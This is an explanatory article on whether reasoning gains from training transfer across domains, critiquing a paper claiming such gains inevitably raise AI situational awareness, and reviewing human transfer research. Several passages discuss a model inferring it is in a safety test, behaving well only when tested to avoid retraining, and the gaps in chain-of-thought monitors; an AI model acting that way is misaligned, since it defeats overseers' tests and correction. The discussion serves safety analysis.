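# Whether reasoning ability can be improved in one domain without improving it in others

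## What it means to improve reasoning in one domain only

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Since about 2024, developers have added a stage of training meant to improve these models' reasoning, which means reaching a conclusion from the information at hand through intermediate steps. Most of this training uses mathematics and computer code, because a program can check the answers. People then use the same models for medicine, law and much else.

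Improving reasoning in one domain only means making a model better at one class of problems with a common subject matter while leaving its reasoning in other domains unchanged. For example, training a model only on mathematics problems could also change how well it codes, reasons about medicine, or reasons about itself, including whether its current conversation is a safety test. Coding and medical reasoning affect how useful the model is. Reasoning about itself matters for safety, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test. The effect of training in one domain on reasoning in another is called *transfer*, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

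In one experiment, the effect of mathematics training on coding and medicine depended on the training method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning raised its coding score from 29.7% to 40.6% and its score on medical exam questions from 37.6% to 40.2%. Training it to imitate written solutions lowered both scores, to 21.9% and 34.8%. None of the twelve tests included questions about the model itself.

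### How training for reasoning works

Every such model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds it an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts each next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the right word slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal of mathematics, medicine and programming, but which the developer has not yet trained to follow instructions or work through problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the further training that follows. Two kinds of this training matter for reasoning.

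In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate written solutions by predicting them word by word, as in pretraining. The solutions often come from a stronger model. Huan and colleagues had a larger model solve their mathematics problems and kept only the solutions that ended in the right answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several attempts at the same problem without being given a worked solution. A program checks each final answer, and the training algorithm makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Suppose three of eight attempts are right. Each right attempt scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.375. The algorithm raises the probability of the word choices in a right attempt in proportion to 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and lowers the probability of those in a wrong attempt in proportion to 0.375. (GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm,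 also divides both numbers by the spread of the scores.) Training repeats this process thousands of times, one problem after another. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

How the check works depends on the domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) checked mathematics by comparing the model's final answer with a key. For code, they ran the model's program against test cases and gave the reward only if every case passed. For open-ended science questions, they had a second, small language model judge the answer. In all three domains, the reward depended only on the end result, not on the steps in between.

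Those steps are the *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately proposed a sugar cube, then strained to interpret each line to fit. A model with a chain of thought worked through the lines one at a time, considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chose the coffee bean.

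Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right, and Pass@N is the share that it solves at least once in N attempts. Kearns (2026) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that AI researchers mostly report such scores as if they were the ability itself. Much of the difficulty in measuring transfer comes from the difference between scores and ability.

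### A missing fact and a missing inference

A model can fail a medical question because it lacks a fact or because it fails to draw an inference from facts it knows. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu et al., 2025) gives examples of both kinds of question. One asks which gene regulates dentin mineralization, and a model that lacks this fact will not find it by reasoning more. Another asks for the best treatment for a 45-year-old mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor and is pale, sweating and wheezing, with contracted pupils. A model may know that certain pesticides produce these signs and that atropine counters them, and still fail because it does not infer from the tractor that he was exposed to a pesticide.

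Mathematics problems contain no facts about dentin, so if mathematics training helps with medicine at all, one would expect it to help with questions like the one about the mechanic. Its effect on a medical benchmark therefore depends on how many such questions the benchmark has. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% needed complex reasoning. At that proportion, training that raised accuracy on the reasoning questions by ten points and changed nothing else would raise the overall score by about 3.3 points.

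The sorting is rough, though. The classifier matched the benchmark's expert labels on 81% of test questions, while a medical expert matched them on 79% and a rule based only on word count matched them on 72%, so some of what the classifier detects may be question length. Training on one category can also improve results on the other. When Thapa and colleagues applied RL to reasoning-heavy questions, scores on knowledge questions rose too.

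A model's reasoning about itself also requires knowledge and inference. To work out that it is in a safety test, a model needs to know what such tests usually look like and infer that the present conversation looks like one.

### Three claims behind one phrase

People who say reasoning "cannot be isolated" in one domain may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

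The most modest claim is that training in one domain *usually* affects others. Because this claim is about frequency, it can be settled by testing models in several domains before and after training them in one, and repeating this with other models and methods. Frequent gains or losses outside the trained domain would support the claim. It would fail if most such experiments found no change there larger than measurement noise. Huan and colleagues found both gains and losses, and both fit the claim.

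A much stronger claim is that better reasoning in one domain *always improves* reasoning in the others. No number of positive results can prove this. A single counterexample would refute it, but counterexamples are hard to confirm. Suppose a model's coding scores fall after it is trained to imitate mathematics solutions. The model may reason better but have lost something else the test requires, such as the habit of following instructions. (Researchers call such losses *forgetting*.) A defender can also reply that the training taught only tricks for mathematics, not general reasoning. *The Reasoning Trap*, a position paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), includes a similar proviso in its version of the claim. In that version, the gain in other domains is never negative, and it is positive whenever the improvement is in general inference rather than memorized material. This proviso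 is reasonable if researchers can tell a general improvement from a narrow one before checking whether it transferred. Otherwise, the claim is true by definition and no experiment can test it.

The remaining claim is that *no method could prevent* the spread, even one designed for the purpose. Ordinary mathematics training is not designed to hold other abilities fixed, so its spillover is weak evidence about what a deliberate attempt could achieve. A single method that improved a system's mathematics while keeping its reasoning about itself at the same level would refute the claim. Failed attempts support it only a little, since a later one may succeed, so establishing it would require an argument from principle. Sahoo and colleagues offer one. They conclude that no general method can improve reasoning about external subjects while "provably preventing" any increase in self-directed reasoning.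 A method that worked in practice but came without a proof would not contradict this conclusion.

### Higher scores without new reasoning

Two confounds turn up again and again in this research. One is that the model has merely learned where to put its answer.

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives the example of a science benchmark question about a runner's average speed. A base model ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After RL on mathematics, the same model ends with a B inside a box, a typesetting convention for final answers in mathematics. Both answers are right, but a scoring program that looks only inside the box marks the base model wrong. Over 500 questions from that benchmark, such a program measured a gain of 30.6 points from RL, while a program that reads a stated answer in either form measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses.

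Lyu then pooled the multiple-choice results outside mathematics for four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each consisting of a base model and its RL-trained successor. Format accounted for 82% of the gain measured by the common scoring programs. This figure may not apply to published results, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts and did not re-score any published ones. Format also accounted for only about 2% of the gain in the one larger pair with gains to analyse, at 32 billion parameters, apparently because the larger base model already boxed its answers when prompted to.

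In mathematics too, learning the correct format explains only part of the improvement. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), training with a reward for correct formatting alone worked about as well as training with a reward for correct answers for the first 15 steps, but then stopped producing gains. Cheng and colleagues tried to get past this early phase by continuing every training run until accuracy levelled off, and they repeated their experiments on a larger model that followed instructions better from the start. This makes the trained models comparable with one another, but it helps less in comparing them with the base model, which never went through that phase.

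The other confound is *elicitation*, where training makes a model use an ability it already had rather than teaching it a new one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model that solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems, on average over repeated attempts, with an RL-trained version that solved 19.3%. The trained version consistently opened with the word "Alright". When they forced the base model to begin with that word and changed nothing else, it solved 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. When they allowed 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems at least once and the trained one 61.4%. By that measure, RL made correct answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve.

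Researchers still disagree about whether this holds generally. RL can only reward answers the model already produces occasionally, which supports the view that it draws out abilities the model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model assemble chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. Cheng and colleagues also found that RL extended the range of logic-grid puzzles their models could solve when given many attempts. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about their own figures because a finite number of attempts does not reveal everything a model can do.

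A gain in another domain counts as transfer even if training only elicits an ability the model already had. If mathematics training leads a model to check its code, its coding has improved. But elicitation changes what a method for confining reasoning gains to one domain would have to achieve. If the base model can already reason about itself, leaving out the mathematics training does not remove that ability, and a well-chosen prompt might still bring it out.

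### Why correlated scores do not show transfer

Models that do well on mathematics benchmarks tend to do well on coding benchmarks and on most others. *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. These correlations do not establish that mathematics and coding draw on a single ability, or that improving one would improve the other.

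The figures do not support this, because they compare different models, which differ in many respects at once. Schoolchildren with bigger feet read better, but only because they tend to be older. Size has a similar effect on language models' scores. Kearns analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant common factor in the scores appeared to be a proxy for model size. Release date matters too, since models from different years differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI itself notes. Developers may also add both mathematics and coding data to the same new model, which raises both scores even if neither kind of data helps with the other subject.

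An experiment can show transfer if it trains one base model in one domain, changes nothing else, and tests the other domains before and after training with a program that scores both versions' answers the same way. Huan and colleagues trained two models from the same base model on the same mathematics problems, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the other with reinforcement learning (RL). Their average mathematics scores were close, at 49.8% after SFT and 53.8% after RL, but their coding scores differed by almost 19 points.

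## The formal argument that reasoning gains cannot be confined

An experiment such as the one by Huan and colleagues can show how one kind of mathematics training affected a model's coding, but not what every possible kind of training must do. Sahoo and colleagues try to settle that broader question by argument, in a position paper for a workshop on logical reasoning at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They argue that researchers cannot make models reason more reliably about medicine, law and science without also making them better at reasoning about themselves. They call this the *non-separability* of reasoning improvement.

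They worry about *situational awareness*, which is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to reason from that knowledge. They divide it into five levels. At level 1 a model can identify itself as an AI, and at level 2 it can tell a test from real use. At level 3 it understands how its developers trained it. At level 4 it reasons about how its answers will affect whether developers release or modify it, and at level 5 it can predict its own behaviour. They consider levels 4 and 5 the dangerous ones because those levels make strategic behaviour possible.

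Ordinary inference could carry a model some way up this ladder. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that questions in safety tests tend to get more and more sensitive, and the current user's questions are following that pattern. The model can infer that it is probably in a safety test. If it also knows that developers retrain models that fail such tests, it can infer that failing would get it changed. A weak reasoner might make either inference alone, but a stronger one could chain them. Neither inference requires a special ability to introspect, since a model would reason in the same way to diagnose a patient.

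### Valid rules hold for any subject

The formal argument starts from logic. An inference rule is *valid* if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever they are about. The standard example is modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Sahoo and colleagues write D_ext for the domain of statements about the external world, D_self for statements about the reasoning system itself, and r for a valid rule. Their Proposition 1 is then:

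r is valid over D_ext ⟺ r is valid over D_self

The double arrow means that each side holds exactly when the other does. The proof is that validity depends on an argument's form, not its subject. "If this is gold, it conducts electricity" has the same form as "if this is a safety test, my answers affect my release", so modus ponens applies equally to both.

This is correct but tells us very little. A valid rule is by definition valid for every subject, so both sides of the double arrow are already true. The proposition would have more content if "valid over D_ext" meant only that a rule never fails on statements about the outside world, but then it would be false. For example, the assumption that a prediction does not change its outcome is safe for a forecaster predicting an eclipse, but not for a model predicting its own answers.

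The larger problem is that the proposition concerns rules, while the conclusion Sahoo and colleagues need concerns a model's skill in applying them. Long multiplication works for numbers of any length, yet a child who can multiply two-digit numbers may go wrong with six-digit ones. In the last lines of the appendix, Sahoo and colleagues move from rules to skill when they write that a system that can apply a rule about "all x" to mammals has "simultaneously learned" to apply it to AI systems. The definition of validity does not support this claim about learning. Neither people nor language models apply valid rules equally well to all content. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) recounts that both judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion is believable.

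Proposition 1 also covers only one of the kinds of reasoning the paper is about. Sahoo and colleagues distinguish deduction, which draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are, from induction, which generalizes from observations, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation of them. They define inductive conclusions as only probable, so induction is not valid in the proposition's sense. The strength of an inductive inference depends heavily on its subject. A chemist who melts one sample of pure copper learns the melting point of all pure copper, but a teacher who measures one pupil's height learns almost nothing about the heights of the others, even though the two inferences have the same form.

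According to Sahoo and colleagues, a model climbs the ladder from level 1 to level 2 by induction and from level 2 to level 3 by abduction. Only the step to level 4 is purely deductive, so the logical guarantee does not cover the two steps a model would have to take first.

### What "general purpose" means

Proposition 2 is about the model. ΔR(s, D) stands for the change in system s's reasoning over a domain D. For any "general purpose" improvement, Sahoo and colleagues claim:

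ΔR(s, D_ext) > 0 ⟹ ΔR(s, D_self) ≥ 0

This is the earlier claim, including the condition that the gain is strictly positive when general inference improves. The appendix goes further and concludes that the gain is positive for every general-purpose improvement researchers currently pursue.

A model that got much better at mathematics without any change in its reasoning about itself would satisfy "≥ 0", and that is the result a developer who wants to confine the gain hopes for. Only "> 0" rules out this result, so the case against confinement depends on the stronger claim.

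The proposition depends largely on the meaning of "general purpose", which Sahoo and colleagues never define precisely. If only successful transfer can show that an improvement was general, the proposition is true by definition. If the term refers to popular methods such as chain-of-thought training, the proposition is a prediction, and the coding losses that Huan and colleagues found after imitation training are evidence against it. Although coding is not self-directed reasoning, an argument from shared machinery should apply equally to both.

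A better reading is that a general-purpose improvement strengthens some mechanism the model uses in many domains. Researchers could then look for the mechanism before measuring any transfer, so the proposition would be neither empty nor merely a prediction. Someone would still have to show that a given kind of training strengthens such a mechanism. The appendix tries to do roughly this for three kinds of training.

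### Chains of thought, reward models and solvers

Chain-of-thought training teaches a model to break a problem into steps. Sahoo and colleagues point out that a prompt about metals and a prompt about AI systems pass through the same layers and attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another). Training stores the improved ability in the weights of these shared components, so Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the improvement applies to both prompts.

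Using one network for every domain does not imply that reasoning gains in one domain must spread to others. The weights that hold the capitals of Peru and France are in the same network, but correcting a model's mistake about one capital need not correct a mistake about the other. The network can process inputs differently depending on their particular words.

An experiment with small networks shows this happening with a reasoning skill. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to continue simple patterns. Each problem contained an example of three arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by two new words, and the network had to supply the missing third. If the example is "cup tree tree" and the new words are "lamp road", the answer is "road". Some training sets allowed a shortcut, because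 half of the vocabulary appeared only in the A role and the other half only in the B role. When the example ended in a B word, a network could answer with the B word of the new pair without working out the pattern.

Networks trained with the shortcut scored near the maximum on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then swapped the roles, using the A words as B and the B words as A. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words trained with the full shortcut could not solve these problems. Although every word went through the same weights, their skill depended on which words filled which role. Networks with larger vocabularies handled the swapped problems even after training with the full shortcut.

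Li and Webb also removed features of the architecture that seemed suited to abstract rules, and tried a simpler kind of network without attention heads. These networks could still learn to represent the pattern independently of the words. Whether they did depended mainly on how varied the training data was. This is a problem for inferring a general skill from the architecture alone, as the chain-of-thought argument does. The experiment shows that shared weights do not guarantee shared skills. It does not show how mathematics training affects a large model, because the networks were tiny compared with commercial models and did only one artificial task.

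The next case in the appendix is training with reward models, which score the quality of another model's reasoning. The score depends on clear premises, valid steps and a coherent conclusion, whatever the subject. Sahoo and colleagues infer that what the trained model learns is independent of the subject too. But the developer still chooses which problems the model practises on. If those problems all come from one subject, it is an open question how well the model would reason about others, even though the scoring criteria are general.

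Much of today's reinforcement learning for reasoning, including that of Cheng and colleagues, does not score the reasoning steps. It reinforces whatever leads to more right answers, which may include careful inference as well as tricks that work only on competition mathematics.

Symbolic solvers, by contrast, are separate programs that formally check whether a conclusion follows. The model translates a problem into the solver's language and interprets the result. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes such a system for syllogisms, arguments like "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". One component translates ordinary sentences into logical formulas, another rewrites the formulas in the required syntax, and the theorem prover Prover9 checks whether the argument is valid.

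The appeal to form is most convincing here, because a theorem prover handles only symbols and so is equally reliable on statements about an AI system and statements about metals. The model might still translate medical sentences into symbols well and sentences about itself badly, but that seems a smaller worry than the ones above. But the prover is a separate program, and a developer can decide which requests reach it, so this improvement is the easiest of the three to withhold, even though it is the most general.

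Sahoo and colleagues admit one exception. If training adds only facts, such as medical facts, the model will answer more medical questions without inferring any better, and its reasoning about itself will not change. They set this case aside because they don't count it as an improvement in reasoning. However, training can also teach techniques that go beyond isolated facts but are narrower than general inference. A student who learns when to integrate by parts, or how to choose a helpful construction in geometry, has become better at reasoning about mathematics, but it is hard to see why the student's reasoning about anything else should improve. If mathematics training mostly teaches a model techniques like these, the model could reason better about mathematics without reasoning any better about itself.

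Proponents of this argument also say that no existing method for improving reasoning includes a filter that restricts the improvement to certain subjects. That may be true, but few developers have had a reason to build such a filter, so its absence does not show that one is impossible.

### From better reasoning to greater awareness

Theorem 1 connects reasoning to situational awareness. P_self is the set of premises that the system has about itself, SA(s) is its level of situational awareness, and s′ is the same system after training. If P_self contains at least one premise, then according to Sahoo and colleagues:

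ΔR(s, D_ext) > 0 ⟹ SA(s′) ≥ SA(s)

They say the level strictly rises if the gain in reasoning is large enough. The theorem as stated covers any improvement in external reasoning, but its proof relies on Proposition 2 and so covers only general-purpose improvements.

The proof begins with the observation that leading models do have premises about themselves. They can name their developer and the date at which their training data ends, and a conversation gives them further clues. By Proposition 2, a better reasoner can do more with these premises. Sahoo and colleagues write Cn(s, P_self) for the conclusions that system s can derive from them, and claim that the new set contains all of the old one:

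Cn(s′, P_self) ⊇ Cn(s, P_self)

Some of the added conclusions will be about tests, training or the consequences of the model's answers. Greater awareness, as the levels are defined, means having such conclusions.

The claim about the two sets rests on the premise that better inference never removes a conclusion the system could already derive. This is true of a formal system in logic, where adding a rule leaves every old theorem a theorem. But training a neural network changes weights that existing abilities also depend on. If training causes forgetting, the model can lose conclusions it could previously reach.

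Even a reasoner that forgot nothing would drop some of its conclusions. Suppose a model infers from every question about poisons that it is in a safety test. As it gets better at weighing evidence, it should drop this conclusion when the user is plainly a toxicologist with a routine problem. Its beliefs about its situation then become more accurate because it has stopped drawing an inference. In induction and abduction generally, new evidence or better judgement can overturn a conclusion that once seemed reasonable.

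The condition on premises is also too weak. A model that knows only that it is a language model satisfies it, but cannot infer from that premise alone that it is in a safety test. The inference described earlier needed two more premises, one about what safety tests are like and one about what the present conversation is like. If a test looks exactly like ordinary use, no reasoner, however good, can obtain the second premise. Sahoo and colleagues open their paper with Sherlock Holmes, who could infer a stranger's recent travels from the marks on his boots. Holmes also needed premises for that inference, because he had to know a lot already about boots and where people walk in them.

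Finally, "SA(s′) ≥ SA(s)" has a clear meaning only if SA(s) is a single quantity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that recent work disputes whether even evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is one capability. If the parts of situational awareness can change independently, a model might get better at spotting tests and worse at predicting its own behaviour, and it would be unclear whether its overall situational awareness had risen or fallen.

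### Filters from inside and outside

Corollary 1 is the earlier claim that no general method can provably keep a gain in external reasoning from reaching self-directed reasoning. It does not follow from Theorem 1, because "≥" allows the level to stay the same. It would need the stricter claim from the appendix to hold for every possible method, not just three existing kinds. Sahoo and colleagues therefore defend it separately, by arguing against two ways a developer might try to confine the gain.

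One proposal for confining the gains is to remove all text about AI systems from the training data. Proponents of the argument reply that a model does not need such text to reason about itself. It needs general inference rules, which it can learn from other material, and premises about itself, which a conversation can supply. This may be right, but it assumes that the model learns its inference rules in a general form, which is the point in dispute. Their other reply is stronger. Reasoning about AI systems in general is reasoning about the outside world and about the model at the same time, so no filter can cleanly separate the two, wherever the developer applies it.

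The other way is to design the model to block reasoning about itself as it arises. Sahoo and colleagues object that the model would first have to recognize this reasoning as being about itself, which would already be a weaker form of the self-awareness the design was meant to prevent.

But the developer can have a separate program do the recognizing instead of the model. The developer knows which model is running, so the program can read that model's chain of thought and step in when the reasoning turns to the model's own training or to whether it is in a test. This works whether or not the model has any self-knowledge. Even a filter inside the model might need only level 1, the model's ability to identify itself as an AI. Sahoo and colleagues say that leading models already have this ability, so such a filter would add no new awareness and might still block the strategic reasoning of levels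 4 and 5.

The paper does give a general argument against using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. A monitor that can follow sophisticated reasoning must reason well itself, so by Proposition 2 it might also become situationally aware and need its own monitor. This is a reason to worry about trusting a very capable monitor, but it doesn't support the claim that recognizing text about another system requires knowledge of oneself. A simple classifier with little reasoning ability could do some of the monitoring.

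The practical difficulties seem more serious than the logical ones. An outside filter can check only what the model writes down, and a strict filter would also block legitimate questions about how language models work.

These reasons to expect leaks support a modest version of the corollary, that nobody can guarantee a filter will catch everything.

Sahoo and colleagues concede most of the rest. They say that partial mitigation "remains viable", for example by steering a model's internal activity away from representations of itself or monitoring its reasoning as it runs. They compare this to making a lock harder to pick without making it unpickable. For many developers, that would be enough. In an appendix, they say they are not claiming that current models are dangerously aware of their situation, that better reasoning will inevitably lead to catastrophe, or that research on logical reasoning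 should stop. Yet in the same appendix they describe the risks as "entailments of the mathematics of reasoning itself", which is far more than their propositions establish. Their main policy proposal, that researchers who report a reasoning gain should also test for situational awareness, requires only the weaker premise that gains often spread.

### The compound formula

The paper also contains a formula for what happens when several kinds of reasoning improve together. δ_D, δ_I and δ_A are the gains in deduction, induction and abduction, and ΔSA is the resulting change in situational awareness:

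ΔSA ∝ (1 + δ_D)(1 + δ_I)(1 + δ_A) − 1

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A gain of 0.1 in each kind of reasoning makes the right-hand side 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.331, while a gain of 0.3 in deduction alone makes it 1.3 − 1 = 0.300. The gains add up to 0.3 in both cases. The extra 0.031 comes from multiplying them together, with 0.03 from the three pairs and 0.001 from all three at once. In Sahoo and colleagues' larger example, three gains of 0.3 give 1.197, which is 33% more than the 0.9 from a single gain of 0.9. They conclude that balanced progress is disproportionately dangerous.

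They posit this formula without deriving it from the propositions or fitting it to data. They justify multiplying by saying that the kinds of reasoning help one another. For instance, a pattern that a model finds by induction can serve as a premise for deduction. That makes some interaction plausible, but it does not show that this formula is the right one. If the gains were added instead, the balanced and the concentrated improvement would both give 0.3. If awareness depended on whichever kind of reasoning had improved most, the concentrated improvement would give 0.3 and the balanced one 0.1.

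The formula also fits badly with the ladder. A model at level 1 supposedly needs induction to reach level 2, so a gain in deduction alone should leave it at level 1, but the formula still adds the full 0.3. It is also unclear what 0.3 would measure, since the levels are an ordered list of abilities with no defined distance between them.

### A version that survives the objections

A narrower argument avoids most of these problems. Suppose training improves a mechanism that responds to an argument's form rather than its subject, and the model uses this mechanism when it reasons about itself. If the model also has the premises it needs, its reasoning about itself will improve, unless the training has damaged something else the task requires. This argument is not circular, because researchers could check each condition without first measuring the transfer. However, it does not show that confining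 reasoning gains is impossible, because any of the conditions can fail.

There is good evidence that mechanisms of the right kind exist. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) examined Llama3-70B, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. They found that attention heads in its early layers convert words into abstract variables, like the A and B of a pattern, based on how the words relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern using these variables, and later heads convert the result back into words.

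Li and Webb tested how far their small networks relied on variables of this sort. They averaged a network's internal activity at the third word of many ABA examples, did the same for ABB examples, and then swapped one average for the other while the network was solving a problem. If the network represents the pattern abstractly, the swap should make it give the other pattern's answer. This happened in 98% of trials when training had offered no shortcut and in almost none when it had offered the full shortcut. In networks with a vocabulary of 100 words, the rate was 5% after training on two patterns and 95% after training on ten. The rate also rose sharply in some networks when training continued long after they had reached high accuracy, so a skill that starts out tied to particular words may not stay tied to them.

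None of this shows that mathematics training strengthens such a mechanism in a large model. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports that current models have a key limitation in capturing logical structure, and that encoding the structure explicitly helps them generalize. If models' existing mechanisms were fully general, explicit encoding would probably help less.

A model that has such a mechanism won't necessarily use it on new content. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) studied how GPT-2 Medium, a small early language model, completes "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The model initially tends to repeat B from the first premise, but one attention head suppresses B, which lets the model give the correct answer, C. They identified the circuit using only letters, then tested it on arguments about real things, some with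 true premises and some with false ones, such as that all people are blond. The model still needed the same circuit, but heads that carry knowledge of the world interfered with it. The results were more complicated in larger models, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a sign of more interference.

So the model applied a mechanism for letters to sentences about pilots and people, though not cleanly. Sentences about the model itself might cause their own interference, for example from what developers have trained it to say about itself. The premises come mostly from pretraining and the conversation. Mathematics problems supply none of them, so a model that lacks them before mathematics training will still lack them afterwards.

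Under the repaired argument, tying a model's mathematical skill to the surface of familiar problems might stop the skill from spreading, but it would also make the model worse at mathematics. In Li and Webb's networks, varied training data produced mechanisms that responded to form, which allowed skills to survive a change of words. A developer who wants a model to handle unfamiliar mathematics therefore has good reason to use varied data. If large models learn in the same way, a developer who wants to confine the gain would do better to control what the model knows about itself, or whether it applies its reasoning to itself at all.

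## Valid rules and actual skill: logic training in people and content effects in models

Someone can learn a valid rule, apply it correctly to one subject and fail to apply it to another. For more than a century, psychologists have studied when this happens, mostly by training people on one task and testing them on a different one. Their findings may not hold for language models, but human failures still count against the general claim that any reasoner who has learned a rule valid for every subject can use it on every subject.

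### Early experiments on transfer

Educators long believed that studying mathematics or Latin made people reason better about everything, a view called *formal discipline*. *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901) gave some of the first experimental evidence against it. Thorndike and Woodworth trained six people on tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, telling them the true area after each guess. In every case but one, the practice helped more with new areas of a similar shape than with areas of a different shape. They concluded that practice on one task improves another only where the two share identical elements, such as a remembered standard size or a habit of correcting for low guesses.

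A study of six people guessing areas is weak evidence about logic, but the idea of identical elements is still useful here. Modus ponens could be an element that an argument about metals shares with an argument about safety tests, but only if the learner has stored it in a form that fits both, rather than as a fact about metals.

### The four-card problem

The best-known test of whether people apply a logical rule regardless of content is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on the front and a number on the back, show A, B, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on its front, it has an even number on its back."

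The answer is the A and the 7. An odd number on the back of the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel on the other side of the 7. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number too. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes an experiment in which only about 20% of people solved the original problem.

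Yet people easily solve a problem of the same form about a shop. Asked to check that every receipt for more than $20 is signed on the back, they turn over the receipts for large amounts and the unsigned ones. One explanation is that they remember how shops work and do not use a general rule.

Cheng and Holyoak (1985), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas*, tested this explanation with a rule that mentioned no shop, receipt or other familiar content: "If one is to take action A, then one must first satisfy precondition P." About 60% of people still solved the task. Cheng and Holyoak concluded that people reason with rules for broad types of situation, such as permissions, obligations and causes. Holyoak and Cheng (1995) placed these rules midway between knowledge of particular cases and formal logic. People who use them can reason correctly about an unfamiliar permission and still fail on a rule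 about vowels and even numbers.

If that is right, teaching formal logic might do little for the selection task. Cheng and Holyoak tested this in 1986 with Richard Nisbett and Lindsay Oliver, by giving students four selection tasks before and after a 40-hour logic course. The course covered modus ponens, *modus tollens* (from "if P, then Q" and "not Q", conclude "not P") and the common fallacies. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) reports that the students did not improve significantly. According to Lehman and colleagues, a brief lesson about obligations did help, especially on problems that students could interpret as being about obligations.

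So 40 hours of instruction on a rule that holds for any subject matter achieved less than a short lesson on a narrower rule. The test had only four problems, though, and a gain too small to reach significance may still be real. Some psychologists also doubt that the selection task measures reasoning with "if" at all. Using a different kind of test, Stenning (1995), in *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching*, found significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems.

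### Statistics, law and school mathematics

Lehman and colleagues looked for transfer from whole fields of study. They tested first-year graduate students at the University of Michigan and tested them again two years later. The sample had 77 students of law, 87 of medicine, 24 of psychology and 18 of chemistry. Some questions were selection tasks or close relatives of them. Others called for statistical thinking about everyday life, such as why a baseball player who bats .450 in the first two weeks never keeps it up for a whole season. (The early average was probably luck.)

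On the logic problems, the students of law, medicine and psychology improved and the chemistry students did not. Judging from the test statistics, the average gains were modest, at 0.33, 0.35 and 0.47 standard deviations of the individual gains. On the statistical problems, the psychology students gained 1.10 standard deviations and the medical students 0.33, while the law and chemistry students showed no significant change. Lehman and colleagues attribute these results to the kinds of reasoning practised in each field rather than to formal logic. Law students get a lot of practice with permissions and obligations, and psychologists and doctors constantly have to tell one kind of cause from another.

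This explanation fits the results, but the study cannot confirm it. The students had chosen their own fields, and the difference in improvement between fields on the logic problems was not itself significant. A smaller study at the University of California, Los Angeles, did find a significant difference. Third-year students in the social branches of psychology got 51.6% of the logic problems right, against 32.7% for first-years. Among chemistry students, third-years did slightly worse than first-years, at 31.3% against 39.3%. However, the study compared different students in each year, and the two psychology groups had only 17 and 15 students.

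The best evidence that people can learn an abstract rule and apply it to new subjects comes from short lessons in statistics. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger sample tends to resemble the whole population more closely. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett describes two ways of teaching it in under an hour. One uses only abstract cases, such as drawing coloured balls from an urn, and the other uses everyday problems, such as whether a student should trust his own one-day visit to a college or his friends' long experience there. Each method led people to use the rule on new problems, and the two together worked better than either alone. According to Lehman and colleagues, people who trained on one kind of event improved just as much on quite different kinds.

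Nisbett thinks logic is harder to teach than statistics because people start with weaker intuitions about it. Almost everyone has some sense that one meal is a poor guide to a restaurant, and a lesson in statistics sharpens that sense. Few people have a similar sense of why the 7 matters in the card problem. In the research he summarizes, even two years of graduate philosophy did not improve reasoning with "if", though it helped with some syllogisms and with finding counterarguments.

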